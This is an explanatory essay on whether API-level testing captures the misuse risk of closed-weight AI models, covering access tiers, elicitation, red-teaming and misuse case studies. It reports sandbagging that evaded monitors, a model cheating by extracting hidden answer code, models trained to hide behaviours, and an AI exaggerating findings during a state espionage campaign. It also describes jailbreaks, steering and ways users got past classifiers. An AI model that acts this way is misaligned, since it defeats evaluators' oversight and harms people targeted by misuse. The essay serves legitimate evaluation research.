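# Whether API-level testing measures the risk that matters for closed-weight AI models

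## What API-level testing is and what it is asked to show

API-level testing evaluates an AI model using only its inputs and outputs. The tester sends requests through an application programming interface (API), the same kind of connection that paying customers use, and reads the responses. Much of the outside testing of leading commercial models works this way because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models on their own servers. The companies use the results when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and governments increasingly look at them too. Researchers disagree about how much these tests can establish, especially about the risk that someone will use a model to do serious harm.

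Suppose an evaluator with an API key asks a new model to break into a well-defended practice network. The model fails all fifty attempts, and the evaluator reports that it could not complete the task. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but have declined to use it, or the evaluator may not have found the instructions and tools needed to bring it out. Even if the report is right about the product offered at the time, someone who stole a copy of the model might get a different result.

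### The model and the product around it

A language model consists mostly of weights, usually many billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, while developers of closed-weight models keep them on servers they control, so everyone else can only send inputs and read outputs.

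Some safeguards against harmful output are in the model's weights, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Others are outside the weights: classifiers (separate models that screen requests and replies), customer identity checks, monitoring and bans. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model, meaning the trained artefact, from the system, which a company builds by adding an interface, filters and other parts. One model can underlie many systems with different risks.

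GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do much more than most customers can get it to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it is the company's first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability that OpenAI labels Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. The broadly released version reviews code and patches flaws, but according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), it refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw). OpenAI initially reserved the advanced abilities for a group of testers. An evaluator who set Astra such tasks with an ordinary API key would presumably have recorded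 refusals, which accurately reflect how the product behaves but badly understate what the model can do.

Someone who holds a model's weights can therefore do at least as much with them as a user can get from the deployed system with its safeguards on, provided they can also supply the tools and computing power that come with the product. If the deployed product completes a dangerous task, the weights can be used to do it too, but if the product fails, the weights might still be capable of it. A failure is most informative when the model tested is helpful-only, meaning it lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If skilled evaluators work hard on such a model and still cannot get it to do the task, members of the public are unlikely to succeed through a product that also has safeguards.

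OpenAI ran its benchmark of difficult conversations and its jailbreak tests on Astra without system-level safeguards. In the jailbreak tests, testers use adversarial prompts to get past the model's refusals, and OpenAI notes that these tests measure only one layer of protection. Astra's trained refusals were still in place, so neither set of results describes the product on sale or stolen weights. OpenAI left the relevant protections on when it tested how Astra treats users under 18. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that when developers report only results with safeguards on, their systems look less dangerous than they may prove to be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

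### What a low score can mean

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Evaluators rewrite the prompts, give the model tools, let it compute for longer or train it further on similar tasks. Many put it in a scaffold, software that lets the model run programs, keep notes and try again. Charnock and colleagues point out that the scaffold can change performance a great deal while the underlying model stays the same. The ceiling is the highest performance that evaluators can get with a given kind of access and amount of effort. A test can only show that the ceiling is at least as high as the best result so far. One success therefore shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, but the strength of a failure as evidence depends on how hard the evaluator tried.

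Chance also affects the results. Fifty failures in fifty independent attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of just under 6%. That may be tolerable if each attempt takes the attacker a lot of time or money, but not if the attacker can make hundreds. More attempts would reduce the uncertainty, but Charnock and colleagues observe that the rate limits on a commercial interface may prevent an evaluator from running enough for a statistically significant result.

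Refusal is easy to spot when the model declines outright and harder when it gives a vague or half-finished answer. The raw chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model produces before its answer, helps distinguish refusal from a lack of ability, but ordinary customers often see only a summary of it. If the chain of thought contains a correct plan that the model leaves out of its answer, the answer understates the model's ability.

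Even the chain of thought can mislead, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that, in adversarial tests, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. The evidence comes largely from experiments in which researchers instructed the model to evade the monitors, so it does not show that Astra held back in ordinary evaluations. It does mean that an unsuspicious chain of thought is weaker evidence of full effort than it might seem.

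The result of an API-level test can depend on what the evaluator counts as a success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final version, the raw chain of thought and a further version that METR calls "railfree" without defining the term. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded those attempts.

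METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Although it had better access than most evaluators, it needed evidence from outside its own test to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI. An evaluator with black-box access designs inputs, sends them and studies the outputs, as in the fifty attempts on the practice network. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, which might include the probability it assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can use these probabilities to estimate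 how often a given answer would appear without sending the same input thousands of times. White-box access is full use of the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input) and the gradients (which show how a small change in a weight or an input would change the result). An evaluator can then examine the activations for signs of knowledge that never appears in the outputs. The paper also uses the term outside-the-box access for access to documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

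Researchers draw the borders between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box when evaluators train the model on their own examples, and white-box only when evaluators can also choose the mathematical objective of the training. They class the raw chain of thought as black-box because the evaluator still sees only text that the model produced. Hurel and colleagues use the same broad levels but class it as grey-box. Two reports of "black-box testing" may therefore describe different work.

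A developer can let evaluators run white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on its servers, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The dispute is about API-level testing in the narrower sense, where evaluators can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

Even the narrower sense covers several situations. In the taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues, black-box access includes querying an unreleased model with every safeguard on, querying a helpful-only version with the classifiers switched off, and comparing versions from different stages of training. Evaluators who get no access before release and must use the commercial product fall into a lower category, and Charnock and colleagues say that the product's guardrails can hide the model's full capabilities from them.

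Much of the argument about API-level testing depends on which of these versions the evaluator had. Casper and colleagues object that black-box testers cannot study a system's filters apart from the rest of it. That is a serious problem for someone testing the public product, but a much smaller one for someone who can turn the filters off and compare. Their other main objection is that the number of possible inputs is far too large to search, so evaluators must guess which ones matter. This applies equally to a helpful-only model, which has just as many possible inputs as the product.

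The version an evaluator ought to test depends on the threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, with what access, skill and resources, and by what steps. The deployed system matters most if the threat is a malicious customer, but the safeguards on the company's servers are irrelevant if a spy has copied the weights. API-level testing matches the threat if four conditions hold: attackers have no access that evaluators lack, evaluators search at least as hard as attackers will, both of these stay true for as long as the model matters, and no serious harm can come by another route.

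### The access that evaluators have had

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo had an interest in making this point because it was preparing to place its own staff inside AI companies, but other accounts describe similar limits. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators who often had only black-box access, sometimes with chains of thought, and days rather than weeks to work. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers described sharing a single API endpoint with other groups and reaching its usage cap before they could run large evaluations.

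METR has had more than API-level access since at least October 2025, when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Most of what these arrangements added was outside-the-box access. METR learned far more about the companies but, as far as the published terms show, could still examine the models only through their inputs and outputs.

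Access widened again in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Hurel and colleagues include architecture in their definition of white-box access, so even employee-like access is not white-box by their definition.

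OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire taking part. Depending on the assessment, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to a list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms for individual organizations are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists six weeks of access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, which the nonprofit says is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

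Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, which goes well beyond API-level testing. But their main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access is very narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

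The OpenAI assessments mainly address whether a model misbehaves during training and internal use, and whether the company would notice, which is a different danger from the one in the practice-network case. Among the new arrangements, SecureBio's is the clearest example of one that addresses misuse by outsiders. The biosecurity nonprofit is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters places SecureBio in the lowest of Anthropic's three planned access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrowly scoped investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

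## The case that it measures the real threat

Someone who wants to misuse a closed-weight model usually has to open an account, or take over somebody else's, and send requests to the same servers as every other customer. They cannot copy the weights or switch off the classifiers. The case for API-level testing is that an evaluator who uses the same interface well will find out what such a person could achieve. Tests with deeper access would also measure things this person cannot do.

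### The argument step by step

Each way of using a model combines prompts, tools, a scaffold, a computing budget and a type of account, and gives some level of performance on a dangerous task, such as breaking into the practice network. If we set aside effort for now, the attacker's ceiling is the best performance across all the ways open to the attacker (set A), and the evaluator's ceiling is the best across all those open to the evaluator (set E). If E contains everything in A, the attacker's ceiling cannot be higher than the evaluator's, because adding options to a set never lowers its maximum.

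Evaluators and attackers don't try every option in practice, so each group knows only the best result it has found. The argument therefore also depends on evaluators searching at least as hard as attackers. If they do, their best result should be at least as high as the attackers', though attackers can still find a better one by luck.

A simple model puts an upper limit on the chance that evaluators see no successes but attackers get at least one. Suppose all attempts at the task are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that evaluators and attackers make the same number of attempts. If q is the probability that all the evaluators' attempts fail, the attackers succeed at least once with probability 1 − q. The chance that the evaluators see nothing and the attackers succeed is therefore q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. The maximum falls to about 3.5% if the evaluators make ten times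 as many attempts as the attackers, and rises to about 72% if the attackers make ten times as many as the evaluators. The model counts all attackers' attempts together because a single success by any of them may be enough to cause harm.

So far the comparison covers only the day of the test and only people who attack through the interface. To get from there to a claim about the risk from the model, the argument needs two more assumptions, which makes four conditions in all:

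1. Attackers have no access that evaluators lack.
2. Evaluators search at least as hard as attackers.
3. Both of these stay true for as long as the model matters.
4. No serious harm comes by another route.

Condition 3 fails if, for example, the developer offers customers a new way to use the model or attackers discover a better technique after the test. Condition 4 is needed because even a perfect test of what customers can do would miss harm that involves no malicious customer, such as an accident when the developer uses the model internally.

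The argument still holds if evaluators have more access than attackers, as when they test a helpful-only model. Evaluators who have only the public product must also look for jailbreaks, and condition 2 then requires them to be as good at this as attackers are.

If attackers are limited to the API, a high score that depends on having the weights overstates what they can do. One participant in an online discussion of capability tests wrote that a model served "behind a closed API" needs no fine-tuning tests unless the API offers fine-tuning, in which case the tests should take the API's protections into account. But the same commenter thought fine-tuning tests were obviously necessary for measuring the danger from stolen weights or a planned open release. Access to the weights might also help evaluators find weaknesses faster, which would make condition 2 easier to meet even when condition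 1 holds.

This section reconstructs the full argument from several partial claims. The commenter defends only the step about access. The security researchers whose work supports the argument make claims about how real attackers behave and the value of testing whole systems, but they do not conclude that API-level testing is enough for closed-weight models.

### How real attackers behave

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against the many sophisticated attacks on machine learning systems that researchers have published. Some of those attacks use gradients to calculate which change to an input will mislead the model. If criminals relied on such methods, testers without gradients might miss what criminals can do.

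The paper, whose six authors came from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton, draws on three case studies. One concerns Facebook's four-layer spam detector. Its upper layers, which do not necessarily use machine learning, can stop most attacks. Another concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The researchers examined 100 pages that might have been designed to fool it and found simple visual tricks that relied on knowledge of phishing, but no evidence that anyone had used gradients.

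The third case is a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. The winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solutions. On the poster for their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues infer that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort behind an attack, because an attack that needs few queries may need a lot of human time. Similarly, an evaluation team that sends a million automated prompts may search less effectively than a few experts who spend a month on the problem.

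The poster also argues that threat models should be based on cost, since real attackers do not launch attacks that cost more than they are worth. On this view, a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having, because such attackers are more common. This supports testing through the API first, although rare, well-funded attackers may account for much of the risk when the possible harm is very large.

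The evidence on gradients is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues concede on the poster that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove it either way. They studied spam and phishing filters, and evading a filter is a different task from getting a language model to do skilled work. Attackers also cannot directly compute a closed model's gradients without the weights, so the fact that they don't is little evidence of what they would do if they had the weights.

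*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect intruders in computer networks, but it relies on the 2022 paper for evidence that real cases are lacking. It also notes that these systems are not built for outsiders to query, whereas anyone with an account can query a commercial language model.

Microsoft's experience is more relevant here because it concerns generative AI. By October 2024 the company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own products before others do, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods also need a lot of computing power and typically require full access to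 the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. Most jailbreaks that spread on online forums were written by hand.

In one operation the team used only the API to test a model that accepts images and text. The model usually refused text requests for illegal content, but its image input was much easier to exploit. Still, the paper reports the team's experience rather than a controlled comparison, and it gives no figures for how often each kind of method succeeded. It shows that skilled people can find serious weaknesses through an API, but it cannot show how many they missed.

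### Testing the whole system

An attacker who reaches a model through a product faces the whole system built around it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, applications built on the same model can be open to very different attacks, depending on the data and tools each application connects to the model. Testing the bare model may therefore find weaknesses that can't be exploited in the product and miss others that exist only there.

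In one operation, Microsoft's red team combined several handwritten attacks on an application and extracted private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this, because the attack used the application's own data and code.

Harm can also come from tools that the attacker adds. In another operation, the team connected a language model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to build a working demonstration of an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. The team needed no access to the language model beyond its API. An evaluator who studied the weights without building anything around them would not have seen how well the combination worked.

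The risk a model poses also depends on its application. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that using a model to summarise patient records is riskier than using it to help with creative writing. Testing the deployed system with its safeguards on measures this kind of risk more realistically than testing the bare model.

However, Apruzzese and colleagues complain that researchers who evaluate real systems struggle to analyse the results when they cannot see what happens inside those systems. The poster calls for companies to work more closely with researchers, partly for this reason. So the researchers who argue most strongly for realistic threat models also want evaluators to see more than an attacker would.

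### Misuse through accounts

Documented misuse gives more direct evidence that attackers use the interface. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes, with high confidence, to be Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

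The operators got Claude to take part by misleading it about the purpose of the work. Claude then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators relied mostly on freely available security tools, which their own software connected to the model. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and afterwards improved its classifiers.

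GTG-1002 was a well-resourced, state-backed group, yet it worked through a commercial product and put its effort into the scaffold. Such a group might be expected to prefer stolen weights, which it could run without anyone watching. An evaluator with API access could, in principle, have built a similar scaffold and measured what Claude could do with it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases involve biological research that could support weapons development. The first came to light in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced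 the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform could send it to another company's model.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all of it took place on two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design.

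In the third case, a customer of a reseller had a much more capable model, Claude Opus 5, draft a whole grant application in about an hour for research on the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the proposal focused on weakening the virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the classifiers mostly did not interfere there either. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds that might also become medicines.

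Anthropic describes the people in these cases as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm or that the cases are evidence of an imminent attack using Claude. The cases do show that people with relevant skills and laboratories want access to leading American models and will disguise themselves to get it. They also complicate condition 1, because an evaluator who tests Claude alone has not tested a service that combines Claude with a competitor's more permissive model, although API access would not prevent the evaluator from testing that combination.

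The same applies to accounts. In a cybercrime case from the same disclosure, an attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Someone with a stolen key has its owner's permissions, which could be broader than a new customer's. An evaluator who wants to match such an attacker should test with the most permissive account that anyone could plausibly steal.

All of this evidence has a strong selection effect. Anthropic looks for misuse with detection tools, an enforcement team, outside partners and open sources, but it can directly examine only activity on its own service, as its GTG-1002 report acknowledges. Someone who ran stolen weights on private computers would not appear in the account logs, so cases drawn from those logs will consist of account misuse even if other kinds are common. The cases are not a representative sample of account misuse either,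 because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones.

Larger collections have the same limitation. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and investigations. The number shows that misuse through accounts is a regular problem, but not what share of all misuse takes that form. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It may also have missed people who hid their purpose well.

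### Control after release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep monitoring it after testing ends. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that this helped Anthropic discover the biological research.

Monitoring makes mistakes in testing less harmful. Suppose evaluators miss that a model can help with some kind of attack, and a customer discovers it a month later. The developer can ban the customer, train a classifier to recognise similar requests, restrict the ability to approved users or stop offering the model. After the cases in its 2026 disclosure, Anthropic introduced new classifiers for work on explosives and other weapons. A developer that had published the weights could do none of this for copies already downloaded. Monitoring therefore helps with condition 3, since the developer can respond when attackers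 find something the evaluators missed.

How well a developer can limit misuse depends on how quickly it notices and whether its response lasts. The operator of the platform in the first biological case regained access within days of being banned, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the bird flu researcher switched to Haiku 4.5. Another customer used Claude to help build a national surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. A ban ended Claude's part in the design work, but the finished system ran on local models and stayed in operation. For advanced biology, Anthropic concluded that classifiers are not enough and that the only safe way to offer the most capable tools is through programmes for trusted users.

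Giving evaluators deeper access has its own drawbacks. Evaluators need enough access and information to test a system properly, but developers of proprietary models have reasons to limit both. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) calls this a "practical tension" and argues that effective evaluation requires privacy on both sides. One obvious concern is that the weights could leak. Each additional organisation that holds a copy is another place from which someone might steal them, and each additional person with privileged access might be bribed or hacked.

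De facto white-box access reduces this danger because the weights stay with the developer, but it gives attackers a reason to target the evaluators' accounts and computers. If a thief obtained the weights this way, deeper testing would have broken condition 1, because attackers would have access that API-level evaluators lack.

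## The case that it leaves out too much

Casper and colleagues, who make the fullest case against relying on API-level testing, accept that giving evaluators deeper access could lead to a model being leaked. They think developers can keep this risk close to the risk their own employees already pose by running auditors' tools on company servers, hosting auditors in secure rooms on site, and binding them with contracts like those in financial auditing. They argue that with deeper access, evaluators would find faults they would miss by looking only at inputs and outputs. Their paper covers audits in general, including audits for bias, but most of the argument also applies to tests of dangerous capabilities.

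### What outputs leave unclear

No finite number of queries can guarantee that a model lacks a fault, unless the evaluator assumes something about how it behaves on untested inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^100 possible inputs of just 20 tokens, and real prompts can run to many thousands. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that evaluators' guesses about which inputs matter are unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger).

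*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) quantifies how easily random testing can miss a rare fault. Suppose a model misbehaves only on trigger inputs, and each randomly drawn test input has a probability ε of being one. The chance that a test of m inputs includes no triggers is (1 − ε)^m. If ε is one in 1,000, a test of 100 inputs will miss the fault about 90% of the time. The evaluator needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding it, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

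Inputs that are rare in testing may be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is seldom tested in snow but that one customer drives in a snowy region every day. Malicious customers are like that driver, because they concentrate on requests that a broad test samples only occasionally. Skilled evaluators will concentrate on those requests too. Srivastava proves that choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case, but the proof places the triggers at random, so finding one gives no clue to where the others are. Real weaknesses probably cluster, since red-teamers can learn from a prompt that nearly works. Srivastava's argument is a good reason not to claim certainty, but it doesn't measure how much skilled testers miss.

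Black-box testers cannot study a system's filters separately from its model, so they can miss how much its safety depends on the filters. Two products might each block 99 of 100 dangerous requests. In one, a classifier stops 90 and the model refuses nine of the ten that get through. In the other, the classifier stops 99 and the model never refuses anything. An evaluator with an ordinary API key may see the same 99 refusals from both. If attackers later learn to evade the classifier, the first model might still refuse most of their requests, while the second would answer them all.

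When an evaluator finds a failure, the outputs reveal little about its cause. The developer's main remedy is to train the model on the failing examples, which may correct its behavior on those examples but not the underlying fault. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the flaw. Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing to judging software without being able to read or modify its source code.

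Apollo Research, some of whose staff worked on the paper by Casper and colleagues, wrote in its summary of the paper that evaluators should want to know whether a model does the right thing for the right reason. The paper's example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An evaluator who sees only outputs can show that the model gave similar answers to some conservatives and some liberals. An evaluator who can also read the model's activations could test whether a separate classifier can recover the user's politics from them. If it can't, the model is less likely to be acting on the user's politics. A similar test might one day show that a model lacks certain dangerous knowledge. But a poor classifier could miss information that is present, and Casper and colleagues describe these methods as imperfect.

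Srivastava also analyses this kind of internal probe and finds that it overcomes the limit on queries. But the comparison is lopsided because the evaluator with the probe also receives samples of how people really use the model, and in this analysis those samples help more than the probe does. To estimate average harm to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence, that evaluator needs almost 10,000 samples of real use under Srivastava's formula, even if the probe never errs. By a standard statistical bound, an evaluator with no probe could get the same guarantee from 185 of those samples by averaging the harm in the outputs.

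### Deeper access as a faster search

For closed-weight models, the critics' most important claim is that white-box audits find more problems even in a system that "will only be deployed as a black box". Casper and colleagues' main reason is that white-box audits are faster, because gradients guide an evaluator towards inputs that make the model fail, while an evaluator without them has to use trial and error. Attackers usually have no gradients either, but there are many of them and they have months, so they may eventually find failures that an evaluator with an API key and a few days missed. Deeper access would then help to meet condition 2, that evaluators search at least as hard as attackers.

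Attackers can also make some use of gradients without having the target model's weights. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open-weight model and then found to work on those models too. API-level evaluators can do the same, so condition 1 still holds, but they will fall behind attackers if they rely only on handwritten prompts.

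The evidence that gradients speed up the search is strongest for models that process images. Text is harder to search this way because a word, unlike the colour of a pixel, cannot change by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods compete well on language models and that people write some of the most effective attacks, which fits the experience of Microsoft's red team. They still argue that the two kinds of search find different faults. Gradient-based methods often produce strings that look like nonsense, which a person would be very unlikely to think of.

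A fault that an evaluator finds with deeper access may not matter to someone who only has API access. If the evaluator used gradients to find an input, anyone can check whether it works by sending it through the API with the safeguards on. But if the evaluator changed the model's activations or weights, there may be no input that has the same effect.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) examines whether prompts can produce the same activations as steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour, such as complying with requests it would normally refuse. A model with a limit on prompt length can receive only a finite number of prompts, each producing one pattern of activations, whereas steering can produce a continuous range of patterns. The researchers prove that, under realistic assumptions, a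 steered pattern matches no prompt's pattern, with probability 1. They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three open-weight models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Their method recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on every steered pattern. They conclude that successful steering is not evidence that a customer could get the same behaviour with a prompt.

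The proof rules out only an exact match. A point chosen at random on a ruler will almost surely miss every printed line, but it may be very close to one. Similarly, a model with nearly the same activations should give nearly the same output. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. A prompt might also produce the same behaviour through different activations. In one of their tests, as the prompts became better at getting a model to comply, its activations moved further from the steered pattern.

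An internal fault neither proves nor rules out a fault that customers can reach, but it may help predict one. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that some attacks on weights or activations tended to succeed on the same models as attacks by prompt. When assessing the threat from customers, evaluators can treat internal faults as leads that they must confirm through the API.

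Evaluators with deeper access do not always find more. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The success rate was highest, at 51.6 to 58.0%, with three tools that used another model to write many varied inputs. These tools needed more control over the input format than a chat window gives, but no access to the model's internals. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on another group. One of the five cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

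More options can worsen the result that a searcher with a limited budget gets, even though they cannot worsen the best possible result. AuditBench's investigator had a limited budget, and it sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. A more capable investigator might have used the white-box tools better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that such results can vary significantly with how researchers implant the behaviour, and that a tool which helps with implanted behaviours may not help with those that arise naturally. AuditBench also concerns hidden tendencies, not dangerous skills. Even so, it is evidence against a general rule that auditors find more when they can look inside a model.

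### Scores with and without safeguards

Some of what a test of the public product leaves out, such as how the model behaves without its safeguards, is unrelated to the model's internals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want companies to test each model with and without its safeguards and report both results. The results give lower bounds on what a customer could do with the safeguards in place and on what someone could do after bypassing all of them.

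A model may or may not have a dangerous capability, and its safeguards may or may not work. The table shows what an evaluator testing with the safeguards on would see in each of the four cases.

| Dangerous capability? | Safeguards | Test with safeguards on | Advice of Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Effective | Model refuses, low score | Probably safe through an API or as open weights |
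| No | Weak | Model tries and fails, low score | May be safe to release, but later models need better safeguards |
| Yes | Effective | Model refuses, low score | May be safe through a restricted API if the weights are secure |
| Yes | Weak | Model succeeds, high score | Do not release until the safeguards improve |

A score that counts only successes is low in three of the four cases. If the evaluator also records refusals, they can identify the model that tries and fails, but they still can't tell a harmless model that refuses from a dangerous one that refuses. That difference doesn't matter when a customer cannot get past the safeguards, but it matters when someone has stolen the weights, because it determines whether the model can help them do harm.

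Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which touched on dangerous knowledge but were mild enough that the models almost never refused. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with 10 to 15% of the unsafe requests, so they looked equally well protected. But o1's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 70 to 75%, compared with 45% for Gemini. GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 and complied with half of the unsafe requests.

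A model's place in the table depends on how accurate it must be to count as dangerous. At a threshold of 60%, o1 counts as dangerous but effectively safeguarded, and Gemini counts as harmless. At 80%, all four models count as harmless. Bowen and colleagues do not present these results as safety verdicts, and answering chemistry questions is very different from making a weapon.

Their study is also mildly encouraging for API-level testing. It told o1 and Gemini apart with their safeguards still in place, because its multiple-choice questions were close to the dangerous subject but didn't set off refusals. Such questions give a lower bound on what a model knows. A harmless substitute would be harder to find for a long task such as breaking into the practice network, where the evaluator needs to see the model do the dangerous thing.

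One objection, which Bowen and colleagues discuss, is that a company needs only one good argument that a product is safe. If it shows either that the helpful-only model cannot do a harmful task or that the safeguards reliably hold, the other result hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues reply that having both results helps companies and governments plan for safeguard failures and more capable models. This is a good reason to run both tests, but it does little to answer the objection for today's API customers. Testing without safeguards also adds a security risk if a company builds a helpful-only version just for the test, because thieves would want that version.

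### When several evaluators agree

Evaluators who work under the same limits will tend to miss the same things, so a developer who responds to doubts about one evaluator's work by inviting several may still leave the same gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reported that outsiders rarely, if ever, saw a model's internals, training data or chain of thought.

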